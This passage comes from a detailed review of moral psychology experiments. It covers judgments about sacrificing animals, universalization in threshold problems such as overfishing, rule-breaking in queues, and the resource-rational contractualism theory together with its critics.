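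In the first study, 905 Americans read about a virus that would kill 100 individuals unless someone infected ten healthy ones to find a vaccine. Each participant read about only one species. Participants rated the act from 1 (absolutely morally wrong) to 7 (absolutely morally right). They also gave the smallest number of lives saved that would justify killing ten, or said that killing them was never right. The last column of the table gives the median of the smallest numbers participants gave.

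| Victims and beneficiaries | Average rating | "Never right" | Lives saved that would justify killing ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 2.85 | 65% | 100 |
| Pandas | 4.33 | 34% | 50 |
| Dogs | 4.35 | 36% | 50 |
| Chimpanzees | 4.35 | 30% | 45 |
| Squirrels | 4.56 | 39% | 50 |
| Pigs | 4.85 | 25% | 50 |

People were clearly more willing to sacrifice animals, but the last two columns don't fit utilitarianism. A utilitarian would kill 10 pigs to save 11 similar pigs. A quarter of the participants would not kill 10 pigs to save any number, and the median answer among the others was 50. The story's mention of 100 lives may have influenced the numbers people chose, but it can hardly explain why so many refused altogether.

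A second study used the switch and footbridge cases with either humans or zebras. For zebras, the average rating fell from 5.03 for diverting the trolley to 3.95 for pushing a zebra in front of it. Utilitarianism for animals implies that these ratings should be equal, because only the number of zebras saved matters. For humans, the average fell from 4.19 to 2.86. About 100 people read each version, so Caviola and colleagues could have missed a modest difference between the two drops, but the drop for zebras was large by itself.

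In a third study, 113 people judged harms to pigs or humans, and the researchers scored their judgments using process dissociation. Deontological scores were much lower for pigs, while utilitarian scores were somewhat higher, though the latter difference could have been due to chance. Participants were also more accepting of harming pigs for selfish reasons, such as winning money, when the harm outweighed the good. Utilitarians would condemn those harms too, so participants seem to have objected less to harming pigs rather than cared more about outcomes. Changing the act had a broader effect in Ludwig and colleagues' experiments, where harming someone directly, or using the harm as a means, strengthened deontological tendencies and weakened utilitarian ones.

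Kahane and Caviola, in *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?*, take such results to mean that ordinary people are "deontological all the way down". Suppose that people consider killing one individual as bad as failing to save W individuals of the same kind. W is 1 for a core consequentialist and infinite for someone who would never kill. Someone who requires 50 saved lives to justify ten killings has a W of 5. Among participants who gave a number for humans, the median W was 10, but 65% gave none. The same rule can produce all these answers if W is higher for humans than for animals, whereas utilitarianism about animals would require a W of 1 for them.

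When people turn from humans to pigs, the prohibition on killing has to weaken proportionally more than the reason to save. Caviola and colleagues call this pattern "multilevel weighted deontology". If the only difference were that a pig's life counted for a tenth of a human life, both would weaken by the same proportion. Killing ten pigs to save 100 would then be the same comparison as killing ten people to save 100, and W would not change.

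Yes-or-no answers can also make a single weighted rule look like two frameworks. In a fourth study, 142 people each judged all the combinations of humans and pigs. Killing ten pigs to save 100 pigs seemed right to 80%, and killing ten humans to save 100 humans seemed right to 51%. A researcher with only these figures would find that core consequentialism predicts most verdicts about pigs but only about half of those about humans, and might conclude that people change framework. But anyone with a W of 5 will accept a trade of ten lives for 100, just as a utilitarian will. Distinguishing the two requires a less favorable trade, such as ten for 20, which only the utilitarian will accept.

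Caviola and colleagues also cite weaker evidence, that people rated sacrificing animals as less than completely right. In their fifth study, people judged destroying ten paintings or chairs to save 100, and 155 of 177 gave an average rating below the maximum of 7. It seems more likely that many people avoid the end of the scale or suspect a catch in the story than that they feel a duty toward objects. A rating of 5 for pigs could partly have the same explanation. The reaction to pushing zebras is better evidence because it is based on a comparison of ratings on the same scale.

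If the rule stays the same while its weights change, the claim that frameworks depend on the scenario needs qualifying. The relative weight of killing and saving does change with the victim, and in the same direction on average. But it changes gradually, with dogs getting slightly more protection than pigs, and people do not switch from deontology to utilitarianism at any point.

The size of the change also depends on the person. Speciesism is the tendency to give animals less moral value because of their species. In the process dissociation study, people who scored high on speciesism had much lower deontological scores when the victims were pigs (a correlation of −0.65), but the relationship for human victims was weak (−0.17) and could have been due to chance. Two people who agree about the footbridge may disagree about a farmer who kills ten pigs to save the herd, because the change of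 scenario shifts their deontological weights by different amounts.

Some individuals may still fit Nozick's description, even if the average person doesn't. In the fourth study, 46.5% said that killing humans would always be wrong however many other humans it saved, and only 18.3% said the same about pigs. So at least 28% of the participants hold an absolute prohibition for humans but not for pigs. Some of them may be utilitarians about pigs, and others may require more pigs to be saved than a utilitarian would. The study asked everyone for that number in both cases, and Caviola and colleagues have published their data, so anyone can count how many participants said "never" for humans and 11 for pigs.

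## Overfishing and the question "what if everyone did that?"

Many acts that people call wrong have no victim, unlike the choices in a trolley dilemma. One vote almost never decides a national election, and picking one bouquet barely depletes a public park's flowers. People who object to skipping the vote or picking the flowers often ask, "What if everyone did that?" Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, tested whether this question guides people's moral judgments. Their experiments support both sides of the dispute over scenario and person, because people find different reasons convincing for different types of problem, and different people judge the same problem in quite different ways.

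### A hook that harms nobody until many people use it

Twenty people on vacation at a lake all fish there. One of them, John, wants to use a new hook that catches many more fish. If fewer than three people use it, nothing bad will happen. If more than seven use it, the fish population will collapse by the end of the summer. This is a threshold problem, in which an act harms nobody if few people do it but harms everybody if many do.

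Each armed robbery does roughly as much harm as the last, and a driver who picks the wrong side of the road endangers people immediately. A consequentialist can condemn both because a single act makes someone worse off. John's hook, by contrast, benefits him and harms nobody, so a core consequentialist who is sure that nobody else will use it has to permit it. A core deontologist has no objection to the hook either, unless a rule forbids it.

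Someone who universalizes may still object. The relevant question is what would happen if everyone felt free to do the act, not if everyone did it. Society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, but everyone is already free to become one and few people want to. The answer depends on how many people would do the act if they thought it was permissible. Levine and colleagues call these people the "interested parties".

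*When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022) classes universalization as a contractualist method because it checks whether someone is claiming a privilege that he couldn't grant to everyone. But a rule consequentialist could ask almost the same question. If the others want the hook too, there is a case against John whether we ask which rule would be best for everyone or which rule everyone would agree to. Levine and colleagues leave it to future research to separate the two. People who universalize are departing from core consequentialism, but perhaps not from every form of it.

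Let U(n) be how well things go for the group if n people use the hook. If n is the number of interested parties, the universalization model gives the probability that someone finds John's act acceptable as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(τ × [U(0) − U(n)] + β)).

The model compares a world in which nobody feels free to use the hook with one in which all the interested parties use it. The parameter τ is how strongly the difference affects the verdict, and β determines how lenient people are when there is no difference. The outcome model has the same form but considers only the effect of one more user, where a is the number of people already using the hook:

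P = 1 / (1 + exp(τ × [U(a) − U(a + 1)] + β)).

For illustration, suppose that U is 0 while the fish survive and −1 once they are gone, ignoring the value of John's extra fish, and let τ = 3 and β = −1. If none of the other 19 people want the hook, the two worlds are equally good, and the universalization model gives a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. If all 19 want it, U(0) − U(19) is 1, and the probability falls to 1/(1 + e²), or 12%. Counting John as an interested party raises the number of interested people from 0 to 1 in the first case and from 19 to 20 in the second, but changes neither probability.

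Nobody is using the hook in either case, so the outcome model compares U(0) with U(1), which are equal, and gives 73% both times. A pessimist who expected all the interested parties to use the hook would also give the same answer in both cases. With 19 other users, the fish are doomed whether or not John uses it too. The pessimist would object only if the number of interested parties were close to the threshold, where one more hook might matter.

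### Reasons that match the problem

In Study 1, Levine and colleagues asked which reasons people find convincing. They recruited 150 people online and excluded 20 who failed an attention check. The rest read 12 short stories, of four types, about someone doing something wrong. For each story, participants saw the same four explanations of why the act was wrong and could accept any number of them.

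| Type of story | Example | Matching explanation | Responses accepting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Hitting someone | It harmed someone | 90% |
| Unfairness | Not sharing resources | It was unfair | 87% |
| Helping too few | Helping a few people instead of many | The person could have helped more people | 74% |
| Threshold | Taking more fish than is sustainable | If everyone did it, the outcome would be bad | 77% |

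For the threshold stories, far fewer responses accepted the other explanations, with 32% accepting unfairness as the reason, 20% harm, and 9% the failure to help more people. Fewer responses accepted the explanation about everyone doing it for the other types of story, at 52% for harm, 33% for helping too few and 29% for unfairness.

This is the paper's most direct evidence for scenario-dependence, because the same people responded to every type of story. On average across the stories, at least 48% (77 − 29) must have accepted "if everyone did that" for a threshold story and rejected it for a story about unfairness. People rejected the four matching explanations 10%, 13%, 26% and 23% of the time. These rates add up to 72%, so for one typical story of each type, at least 28% of people must have accepted all four matching explanations.

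However, Levine and colleagues wrote the stories and the explanations to match. A participant could also accept an explanation simply because it was true of the story. Punching a stranger harms someone, but taking a few too many fish may not. A utilitarian and a deontologist could both notice this and give identical responses. The question also presupposed that each act was wrong, so the responses, like care scores, concern how people justify a verdict and may not reveal how they reach one.

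### Verdicts about John

In Study 2a, participants judged John themselves after reading one of two versions of a story. In one version, none of the other 19 people want the new hook, because they have enough fish and enjoy a leisurely pace. In the other, all 19 would like to use it, but each has decided not to out of concern for the fish. John has spoken to all of them and knows that nobody else will use the hook. No rule forbids using it.

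When nobody else wanted the hook, 76% of participants found John's act acceptable, but only 44% did when everyone wanted it. Levine and colleagues found similar results for stories about mushrooms, birds, rabbits and clams. John's hook has the same actual effect in both versions, so neither the outcome model nor a fixed rule can explain the difference.

A separate group read the version in which everyone wants the hook and rated explanations of why John's act was wrong. In this group, 86% found the explanation about everyone doing it convincing, but only 56% of the people who judged John thought he was wrong. If the groups were alike, at least 30% of people would accept this explanation of why the act was wrong without thinking it was wrong. It is therefore risky to infer people's verdicts from their responses in Study 1.

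Levine and colleagues treat the 32-point gap between 76% and 44% as a rough estimate of how many people universalize. Since different people read the two versions, the gap gives only a minimum, and the true share could be as high as 56%.

The averages also can't show whether people differ in how they judge. The universalization model reproduces 76% and 44% exactly with τ = 1.39 and β = −1.15, as if everyone universalized, but only weakly and unreliably. But the same percentages would result if a third of people universalized strictly and the rest ignored what the others wanted.

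Some participants may also have been following a norm. If 19 people want to use a hook but refuse to, a reader might infer that the community disapproves of it. Study 2b therefore gave the vacationers the same attitude in both versions. They would like to use the hook but are committed to traditional fishing, and they don't know about any threshold. In one version, the fish population collapses if more than five people use the hook, while in the other the hook is harmless however many people use it. In the first version, 51% of participants found John's act acceptable, compared with 93% in the second. Levine and colleagues estimate that about 35% of people universalized here, although the gap between the two percentages is 42 points.

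The result of Study 2a could come from people who follow their neighbors' example, and the result of Study 2b from cautious consequentialists, who suspect that even one new hook might hurt the fish. A sample containing both kinds of people might therefore show both effects even if nobody universalized. To rule this out, a study has to vary the threshold and the number of interested parties together, as Study 4a did.

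Study 3 examined whose welfare matters when people universalize. Some philosophers who follow Kant hold that an act is wrong if it would defeat its own purpose once everyone felt free to do it. John wants the hook so that he can catch more fish, which he couldn't do if the fish disappeared. Levine and colleagues instead made him a tour-boat operator who wants to use a new motor oil that will kill the fish if too many people use it. His business would survive without the fish, so his plan doesn't defeat itself. Still, 71% accepted his act when nobody else wanted the oil and only 42% when others did. Participants were apparently thinking about the fishermen as well as John, which fits rule consequentialism and contractualism better than this reading of Kant.

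### Different patterns of judgment for the same story

In Study 4a, each person judged John six times in random order, with 0, 2, 7, 8, 13 or 19 other people interested in the hook. For half the participants, the fish could tolerate four users and would die out at seven. For the others, the harm began above ten users and the fish population would collapse at about 13. If eight others want the hook, someone who universalizes should reject it in the first version but accept it in the second. Neither the norm-follower nor the cautious consequentialist has a reason to treat the two versions differently in this way.

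Most participants gave the same verdict all six times, with 55% always accepting John's act and 18% always rejecting it. The other 27% varied their answers, and as a group they became much less accepting at the threshold they had read about. Across the whole sample, a statistical model that included the threshold predicted the answers significantly better than one that used only the number of interested parties.

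The three patterns don't correspond neatly to three frameworks. A consequentialist would always accept John's act, but so would a deontologist who sees no rule against it. Someone who always rejects it may be a consequentialist who believes that even one hook does harm. When Levine and colleagues asked a new group how various numbers of hooks would affect everyone, 14.6% said that even one would make things worse.

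The group whose answers varied is also less uniform than its average suggests. Suppose a participant who means to accept John's act every time has a 5% chance of clicking the wrong button on each question. The chance of at least one slip in six questions is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%, and one slip would put them in this group. Slips alone would not produce a drop in acceptance at the threshold, so many in the group must have been responding to it, but probably not all 27%. Anyone with the published data could count how many people switched from acceptance to rejection just once, at the threshold.

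Levine and colleagues also fitted the universalization model to this group's answers. With a single value each for τ and β, the model closely matched both thresholds. The fit improved when the researchers replaced their idealized U with the other group's estimates of how well things would go, as expected if people were imagining the consequences. But the researchers fitted the model only to people whose answers varied, so the good fit doesn't show how common universalizing is.

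The percentages also describe a selected group. Levine and colleagues recruited 700 people for Study 4a and excluded 350 for failing control questions. It makes sense to exclude people who don't believe that John will be the only user, since they may be worried about real consequences. But the 27% is then a share of only the people who accepted an unusual premise. The share among everyone recruited could be anywhere from about 14% to 64%, depending on how the excluded half would have judged.

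Some universalizing may also have gone undetected because each person answered almost the same question six times in a row. The 27% is below the minimum of 32% that Study 2a implies, perhaps because people repeated their first answer to seem consistent. There is a similar pattern in Study 5, where children aged four to eleven heard about Jimmy, who wants to take a rock from a path for his collection. In one version, no other child wants a rock. In the other, all of them do but have decided to leave the path intact. Judging by the reported effect size, the children's first answers differed by roughly 19 percentage points between the versions. Of the 180 who judged both versions, 79% gave the same answer twice, 14% accepted taking the rock only when nobody else wanted one, and 6% did the reverse, a net shift of eight points. The difference between 19 and eight could be due to chance, but it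 is also what we would expect if some children stuck to their first answer.

The result for first answers did not depend detectably on the children's age, which is still a problem for Kohlberg's view that universalization develops late. Levine and colleagues are cautious about this result because they gave the children fewer checks and a simpler test than the adults.

### Whether the same people always universalize

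Study 4a shows that the problem alone doesn't determine how someone judges it, which is evidence against the purest form of scenario-dependence. It doesn't establish respondent-dependence, because each adult judged only one story in one sitting. The people who universalized about the hook might do so about every threshold problem, might do so for fish but not for clams, or might just have happened to think of it that day.

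Levine and colleagues leave this question open. If the choice of strategy is a stable trait, they want to know what predicts it. If one person uses different strategies at different times, that person needs some way to decide which to use. One proposed solution is resource-rational contractualism. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* (Le Pargneux, 2025) describes this as the view that people approximate the results of negotiation with as little effort as they can. *Resource-rational moral judgment* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2024) found that more people used an effortful method when the stakes were higher.

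To answer the question, researchers would have to test the same people again. They could repeat the six questions about the hook a few weeks later and add six about another story, such as the clams. If people had no lasting strategy and fell into the three patterns at random each time, in the proportions Study 4a found, their patterns would match on two occasions 41% of the time (0.55² + 0.18² + 0.27²). If they matched much more often than that, both for the same story and for different ones, the strategy would look like a stable trait. If they matched often for the hook but only about 41% of the time between the hook and the clams, the strategy would depend on the combination of person and story.

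Even a stable trait of this kind might apply only to threshold problems. Most participants in Study 1 did not think that "if everyone did that" explained what was wrong with treating someone unfairly. People may differ in whether they universalize, but only on the types of problem where universalizing makes sense. In terms of the three hypotheses, that would be a person-by-scenario interaction. To detect it, researchers would need to give the same people other types of problem as well.

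No published study seems to have retested people in this way. The closest is *When it is not out of line to get out of line* (Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023), in which participants judged 39 video game clips of the same type of scene. Eight characters line up for water, and one of them leaves the line to get it sooner. The layout of rocks, paths and wells determines what would happen if all eight did the same. In some scenes everyone would get water at least as quickly, while in others they would block one another. The researchers simulated this for each scene and also measured how the one character's act actually affected the others.

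They then fitted a separate model to each person's ratings. How well things would go if everyone left the line significantly predicted ratings for 64% of participants. Pushing others back in the order was significant for 59%, and the total effect on everyone's waiting time for 51%. These figures add up to more than 100%, which means many participants must have combined considerations that Levine and colleagues model as alternatives.

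The 64% is much higher than the 27% in Study 4a, and the answer format may be part of the reason. Kwon and colleagues used a scale from −50 to 50, which can register a small change of opinion. Participants judging John could only call his act acceptable or not. Someone who became slightly uneasy as more people wanted the hook, but not enough to condemn John, would have been counted among the 55% who always accepted his act. So some people who appear to use different strategies may just give different weight to the same consideration.

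The individual results are also less certain than the averages. The percentages appear to be based on only 39 people, after exclusions, and a weight can fail to reach significance without being zero. The considerations also overlapped, which makes it hard to tell which one a particular person was using. For example, in the model of average ratings, the estimated effect of making others wait longer changed from positive to negative when the researchers left out total waiting time.

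All the scenes were about lines for water, so the study can't show whether the same 64% would universalize about fishing. Kwon and colleagues end by asking whether universalizing is a stable trait or something most people do some of the time. *How do People Universalize?* builds on their work but addresses a separate question, comparing models of how people imagine a world without the line.

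## Breaking a rule when more is at stake

No rule covered John's hook, so people had to work out whether using it was wrong. But everyone knows the rule about waiting in line, along with some exceptions to it. A deli customer who drops his spoon can usually get another without going to the back of the line, but if he wants a second soda, he has to wait. If people follow the rule in one case and think about the consequences in the next, they may be switching frameworks, and a theory should explain what makes them switch.

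### Reasons for cutting in line

For *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, researchers recruited 407 people and kept the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant read about people cutting in line at one of three places: a deli (12 reasons for cutting in), a bathroom (seven) or airport security (six). In the deli, the person cutting in might be a diabetic who urgently needs sugar, a technician there to repair the oven, or someone who just wants a sandwich. Participants said whether each person could go to the front. They also rated how cutting in would affect that person and the people waiting, and what would happen if everyone in the same situation cut in.

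The researchers considered two simple rules. "Never cut in" forbids all 25 acts. "Cut in only if you don't want what the line is for" allows the technician to cut in but not the diabetic or the sandwich buyer. Under either rule, an act is either right or wrong, yet acceptance varied by degrees across cases. The paper's chart appears to list the cases in order of acceptance. The first case listed is the diabetic for the deli, someone about to vomit for the bathroom, and a passenger whose flight leaves in 20 minutes for the airport. The second rule forbids all three to cut in because they want what the others in line want.

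Intermediate percentages alone wouldn't refute a simple rule. Suppose everyone follows the second rule, but 60% of people think the deli line is for buying things and 40% think it is for anything the cashier does. Then 60% will let a customer cut in for a free glass of water, even though each person is applying a rule without exceptions. The researchers acknowledge that people may disagree about what a line is for. The diabetic's case is better evidence because both interpretations include buying food.

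People's verdicts were most closely related to their ratings of what would happen if everyone in that situation cut in. This could explain the verdicts on the spoon and the soda. Few people drop their spoons, so the line would still work if they all went to the front, but a deli that let everyone buying a drink do so would hardly have a line. However, the correlation pools answers from different people, so it may partly reflect differences between them. An easygoing participant, for example, might rate every effect as mild and also accept most of the acts.

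Verdicts also depended on the effects on the people waiting, but the benefit to the person cutting in had no detectable effect. The researchers conclude that participants generally weren't thinking about that benefit, which is hard to believe in the diabetic's case. Their test compared people who had judged the same case, and nearly all of them may have agreed that sugar would help a diabetic a lot. If so, the benefit could strongly affect which cases people accept without helping to predict who accepts a particular case.

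Participants also judged cutting in line differently at the airport than in the other two places. But the reasons for cutting were different there too, and each participant judged only one place, so the study can't show whether anyone has a special standard for airports.

In the video game clips that Kwon and colleagues used, the character always leaves the line for the same reason, to get water sooner, but the effects vary. Every participant accepted leaving the line in at least some of the 39 scenes, so nobody treated the rule as absolute. The predictions of a model that combined universalization with four measures of the actual outcome correlated at 0.89 with the average ratings. Without universalization, the correlation fell to 0.84. Squaring these figures shows that universalization explained about nine percentage points of variance that the outcome measures did not. The full model also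 had the better AIC (314 against 326), a score that penalizes extra terms and is better when lower. Leaving out the harm of losing one's place in the order lowered the correlation slightly more, to 0.83, so both kinds of consideration improved the predictions.

In one scene, a character sneaks onto a narrow path that leads to the only well. This reduces the total waiting time and delays the others only slightly, but participants judged it wrong. If everyone did the same, they would get in each other's way.

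Kwon and colleagues also tried different ways of scoring the imagined free-for-all. Counting its effect on everyone's total time fit the ratings about as well (0.891) as counting only the delays it would cause (0.886). A rule consequentialist would look at total time, while counting only delays is closer to a contractualist's concern with complaints, so these data can't separate the two theories.

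Another group answered the question "What if everyone felt at liberty to leave the line?" Their answers correlated at 0.84 with the researchers' simulation. But even on the same map, the answers varied with what happened after the one character left the line. People seem to have used what they had just watched as a shortcut to answering the harder question.

### Cheap rules and costly agreements

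*Resource-rational contractualism* (Levine, Chater and colleagues, 2024) proposes a theory of why people take moral shortcuts. Tenenbaum, Goodman and colleagues (2025) want to base the decisions of AI systems on this theory. It starts from the idea that morality helps people with conflicting interests find arrangements that benefit all of them. Ideally, everyone affected by a decision would negotiate. Since this is rarely practical, people approximate the agreement they would have reached.

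Levine and colleagues illustrate such agreements with the Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash. It is the division that maximizes the product of what each side gains compared with having no deal. In their example, two people divide ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. If the first person gets x tokens, the product is

x × 2(10 − x),

which is largest when x is 5. The first person then gets $5 and the second $10. A utilitarian would give the second person all ten tokens, because that raises the total from $15 to $20, but the first person would have no reason to agree.

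The solution also depends on what people can get without a deal. If the first person could earn $4 elsewhere, only what she gets above $4 would count as a gain. The product would be (x − 4) × 2(10 − x), which is largest when x is 7. Someone with a better alternative therefore gets more from the deal.

People can save effort in two ways. First, they can replace the negotiation with "virtual bargaining", in which a person imagines what the others would agree to. A doctor does this when she treats an unconscious crash victim on the assumption that he would consent. Relying on earlier agreements takes even less effort. Second, people can replace a deal about one case with a standard they can reuse. They might agree on how much weight each person's welfare gets and then choose whatever has the best weighted outcome, which looks like consequentialism. Or they might agree on a rule about acts, which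 looks like deontology. For example, "wait your turn" saves customers from negotiating each time they buy a sandwich.

Consequentialist and deontological judgments are then two ways of saving effort, and people should choose between methods by comparing the effort with the benefit of a better answer. As an illustration, suppose a rule gives the right answer 90% of the time and careful thought gives it 98% of the time. If careful thought costs 2 units of effort and a wrong answer costs S units, thinking is worthwhile when

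0.08 × S > 2,

or when S is more than 25. When S is 10, a woman who manages her effort well will follow the rule and look like a deontologist. When S is 100, she will think about the case and may look like a consequentialist or a contractualist.

Levine and colleagues' theory therefore predicts that people's approach will depend on the scenario, with rules used for small, familiar problems and more thought put into large or unusual ones. Most people should shift in the same direction, because the stakes are roughly the same whoever is judging. Without such a theory, a researcher who had observed that people follow rules about lines and count lives in hospitals couldn't say what they would do about a third type of problem.

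The theory also allows for differences between people. In the illustration, someone for whom thinking takes twice as much effort should start thinking when S reaches 50 instead of 25, and someone for whom it takes half as much should start at 12.5. Both will follow the rule when S is 10 and think when S is 100, but when S is 30, the first will follow the rule and the second will think. A researcher who studied only problems of that size could wrongly conclude that the two people have different frameworks.

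In this theory, moral judgments depend on the scenario through a person's role as well as through effort. Levine and colleagues describe a kindergarten teacher who gives his pupils' welfare a lot of weight at work and his elderly parents' welfare little, and does the reverse when he visits his parents over the holidays. They argue that this makes sense if the weights come from agreements about his role. It is harder to explain on a standard consequentialist view, which gives a person's welfare the same weight everywhere.

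### Raising the stakes

Much of the evidence for virtual bargaining comes from the story of Hank and his neighbor's blue house. A later study, *When rules are over-ruled* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024), found that people's judgments fit virtual bargaining better than they fit a property rule or a concern for total welfare. Under virtual bargaining, Hank may take the money if he gives the neighbor a large enough share that the neighbor would have agreed.

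Wu and colleagues tested whether people rely on such reasoning more when the stakes are higher. They recruited 220 people, excluded 20 who failed comprehension questions, and had 50 people read each of four stories. Two of the stories were about an urgent care doctor with ten patients in line, who would usually be seen in order of arrival. Symptoms ranged from mild to medium in one version and from medium to severe in the other. In both versions, the sickest patient was further back in line and was sicker than the first patient by the same amount.

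In the other two stories, a stranger offers Hank $50,000 in one and $5 million in the other to paint the front doors of ten neighbors blue. Participants rated following and breaking the rule on separate scales from 1 (very unacceptable) to 7 (very acceptable).

| Story | Act | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Treat the first patient in line | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| Doctor | Treat someone else first | 4.2 | 5.4 |
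| Doors | Turn the stranger away | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| Doors | Carry out the request | 4.4 | 5.3 |

All four averages moved in the direction the theory predicts. In the doctor's case, the act that people found more acceptable also changed. In the case of the doors, refusing remained more acceptable than painting, even for $5 million. The fall from 6.4 to 5.9 is the weakest of the four results because it is significant only on a one-sided test, which tests only for a change in the predicted direction.

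No participant judged both levels of stakes or both dilemmas, so Wu and colleagues didn't observe anyone switching methods. Even if the same people had given all these ratings, they might have used one method throughout. A threshold deontologist, for example, treats the first patient first until the harm to someone else becomes serious enough. Keeping the difference in severity constant only partly solves this problem, because the change from medium to severe symptoms may be a change from discomfort to danger. With the doors, the gain is a hundred times larger, so anyone who weighs money against property rights should become more willing to accept the offer.

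Participants also said how much Hank should give each neighbor if he accepted. When the offer was $5 million, many answers were close to half of the total, or $250,000 per neighbor. When it was $50,000, answers varied more, and more participants chose smaller shares that would roughly compensate for the paint. Wu and colleagues regard the even split as a distinctive sign of contractualist reasoning such as virtual bargaining.

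It could also be a sign of a simple rule. Levine and colleagues describe splitting windfalls evenly as a norm in many cultures, and someone who follows that norm doesn't have to imagine a negotiation. The even split also matches the outcome of only some negotiations. If Hank bargained with each neighbor separately over the $500,000 for that neighbor's door, the Nash solution would give Hank and the neighbor half each. If all 11 people negotiated together and any of them could veto the deal, it would give each person an equal share of about $455,000, so the neighbors would receive 91% of the money in total.

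To identify people who switch, researchers could show the same person several offers. Suppose that each neighbor would accept $500 for a blue door, and that Hank will split whatever he gets evenly with the neighbor. Someone who follows the property rule will reject offers of both $1,000 and $1 million. Someone who always uses virtual bargaining will accept both. Someone who switches will reject $1,000, because so little is at stake that they rely on the rule, but accept $1 million. Trujillo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) work toward a probabilistic model of virtual bargaining as an alternative to a standard rule in *Resource-Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment*. Researchers could use a model of this kind to sort people into these groups.

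Researchers still can't tell from verdicts alone whether a person switches or always weighs the money against the neighbor's rights, since either kind of person would reject the small offer and accept the large one. They would also need evidence of effort. They could hide each patient's symptoms until the participant clicks to see them, then count the clicks. If people switch from following the rule to reasoning about outcomes as the stakes rise, they should look at few patients at low stakes and most of them at high stakes. Wu and colleagues suggest two other tests, limiting people's time and prompting them to think before they answer.

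The study of 25 reasons for cutting in line contains something like the second test. Half of the participants rated the consequences before giving their verdicts, and the other half did so afterwards. If people follow rules because thinking takes effort, those who rated the consequences first should have been more willing to break the rule. The order made no significant difference in any of the 25 cases, although the study had only about 50 people for each order in each place and could have missed moderate effects. The researchers' explanation is that people had already considered the consequences before anyone asked. If they are right, the theory has a problem, because people were making that effort even when the stakes were as low as a dropped spoon.

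The footbridge is a problem at the other extreme, because six lives depend on the decision, yet about half of people refuse to push the man. The theory can explain this if careful thought means asking what the people involved would agree to rather than counting lives, since the man on the bridge wouldn't agree to be pushed. But if the six had negotiated before they knew where each would be, they might all have agreed to the push, because each would have been five times as likely to end up on the track as on the bridge. The theory can therefore explain either answer unless it specifies when the imagined negotiation takes place.

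### Criticism of the theory

In June 2026, *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published 27 commentaries on the theory. Levine and colleagues replied in *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism* (2026). They say the commentaries clarify the theory's limitations, and they revise the theory in response. Their original article already partly answers some of the objections.

In *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism*, Kardos (2026) doubts that moral processes form the hierarchy the theory proposes, with negotiation as the ideal and rules as a substitute. If rules were only a substitute, people with enough time and ability to think would give them up whenever they conflicted with negotiation. But Kardos argues that habitual judgments remain influential, which suggests that computational capacity alone doesn't determine which process people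 use.

The original article describes other advantages of rules. It is easy to see whether someone is following a rule, so rules help people coordinate and decide whom to trust. A woman with plenty of time to think may still have a good reason to follow one. This answers the objection, but it also weakens the prediction about stakes. When more is at stake, accuracy matters more, but coordination and trust may matter more too, and the theory doesn't predict which will matter most.

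Lloyd argues in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism* that the theory has trouble with more judgments than Levine and colleagues admit, and that rival theories have trouble with fewer. Pigs and people who haven't been born can't negotiate, yet some of Caviola and colleagues' participants would never kill pigs to save other pigs.

Levine and colleagues conceded that their theory doesn't cover every moral judgment. It doesn't explain why people condemn acts without victims, such as eating certain foods. It also can't easily explain the belief that everyone has basic rights, because people with little bargaining power would get little from a negotiation. They suggested that this belief may come from standards that people first reached by agreement and then applied to everyone. The same explanation might cover animals, if people extended a weaker form of the rule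 against killing people to pigs. But the theory doesn't specify how far a rule should spread or how much weaker it should become, so it would be equally consistent with people giving pigs no protection.

Another objection is that people may be saving effort in pursuit of a goal other than agreement. Lieder, Cheung and Maier argue in *What is Morality for?* that other moral theories can be combined with limited mental resources in the same way. One of their examples is global consequentialism, which judges everything by its consequences, including rules and ways of making decisions. A global consequentialist would also want people to use simple rules for small problems and think harder about large ones. Wu and colleagues' results therefore support the idea that people save effort but don't show that agreement is the goal.

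To choose between the two theories, researchers need problems in which the best agreement differs from the best total, such as the ten tokens. Levine and colleagues think ordinary people would probably find it fairer to give each person five tokens than to give all ten to the second person. But people's answers to the problem of Jones, Smith and the fruit, where the two theories can also differ, support neither theory when the fruit meets a need. Most people then gave both men the same amount of the vitamin. Few chose the division that bargainers reach from equal halves, and even fewer chose the utilitarian division, which is also the Nash solution if bargaining starts from nothing.

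The Nash solution fails here because it ignores how well each man absorbs the vitamin. Halving what Smith gets from each fruit would halve the product for every division, so the same division would still have the largest product. But the respondents who equalized the vitamin gave Smith more fruit when he absorbed less. Bargaining and utilitarianism both do better in the taste story. A contractualist could explain the vitamin story by saying that people who didn't yet know whose body absorbed less would agree to meet needs equally. That may be right, but then the answer depends, as with the footbridge, on when the imagined negotiation takes place.

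The theory also holds that when circumstances change, people renegotiate their moral standards and reach new agreements. Fu and Mei, in *Moral flexibility without mutual benefits*, challenge this with evidence from the COVID-19 pandemic, when moral change led to lasting disagreement. They argue that social identity, confirmation bias and emotional responses kept people from converging. If they are right, a new type of problem can change how most people judge, but in different directions. That would be a person-by-scenario interaction, whereas the argument from stakes predicts that most people will shift the same way.

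The title of another commentary, *Contractarian partiality, contractualist impartiality, and the question of falsifiability*, raises the question of whether any evidence could count against the theory. The question is reasonable because the theory includes rules, weighted outcomes and imagined agreements, and nearly every verdict matches at least one of them. A defender can explain why people follow a rule when the stakes are high by saying that the rule was accurate enough, and why they break one when the stakes are low by saying that thinking the case through was easy.

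These replies work only if nobody has measured the stakes and the effort beforehand. Wu and colleagues set the stakes in advance, and their prediction could have failed, since the ratings could have moved in the other direction. But they didn't measure effort. In a stricter test, researchers would ask one group how bad a wrong decision would be in each of many stories, and time a second group as they worked out what everyone involved would agree to. The researchers could then predict which stories a third group would judge by a rule. If the third group spent no more effort on the stories where thinking was supposed to be worthwhile, the theory would be wrong about how people choose between methods, whatever verdicts the group gave.

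## Judgments about driving, from small wrongs to fatal crashes

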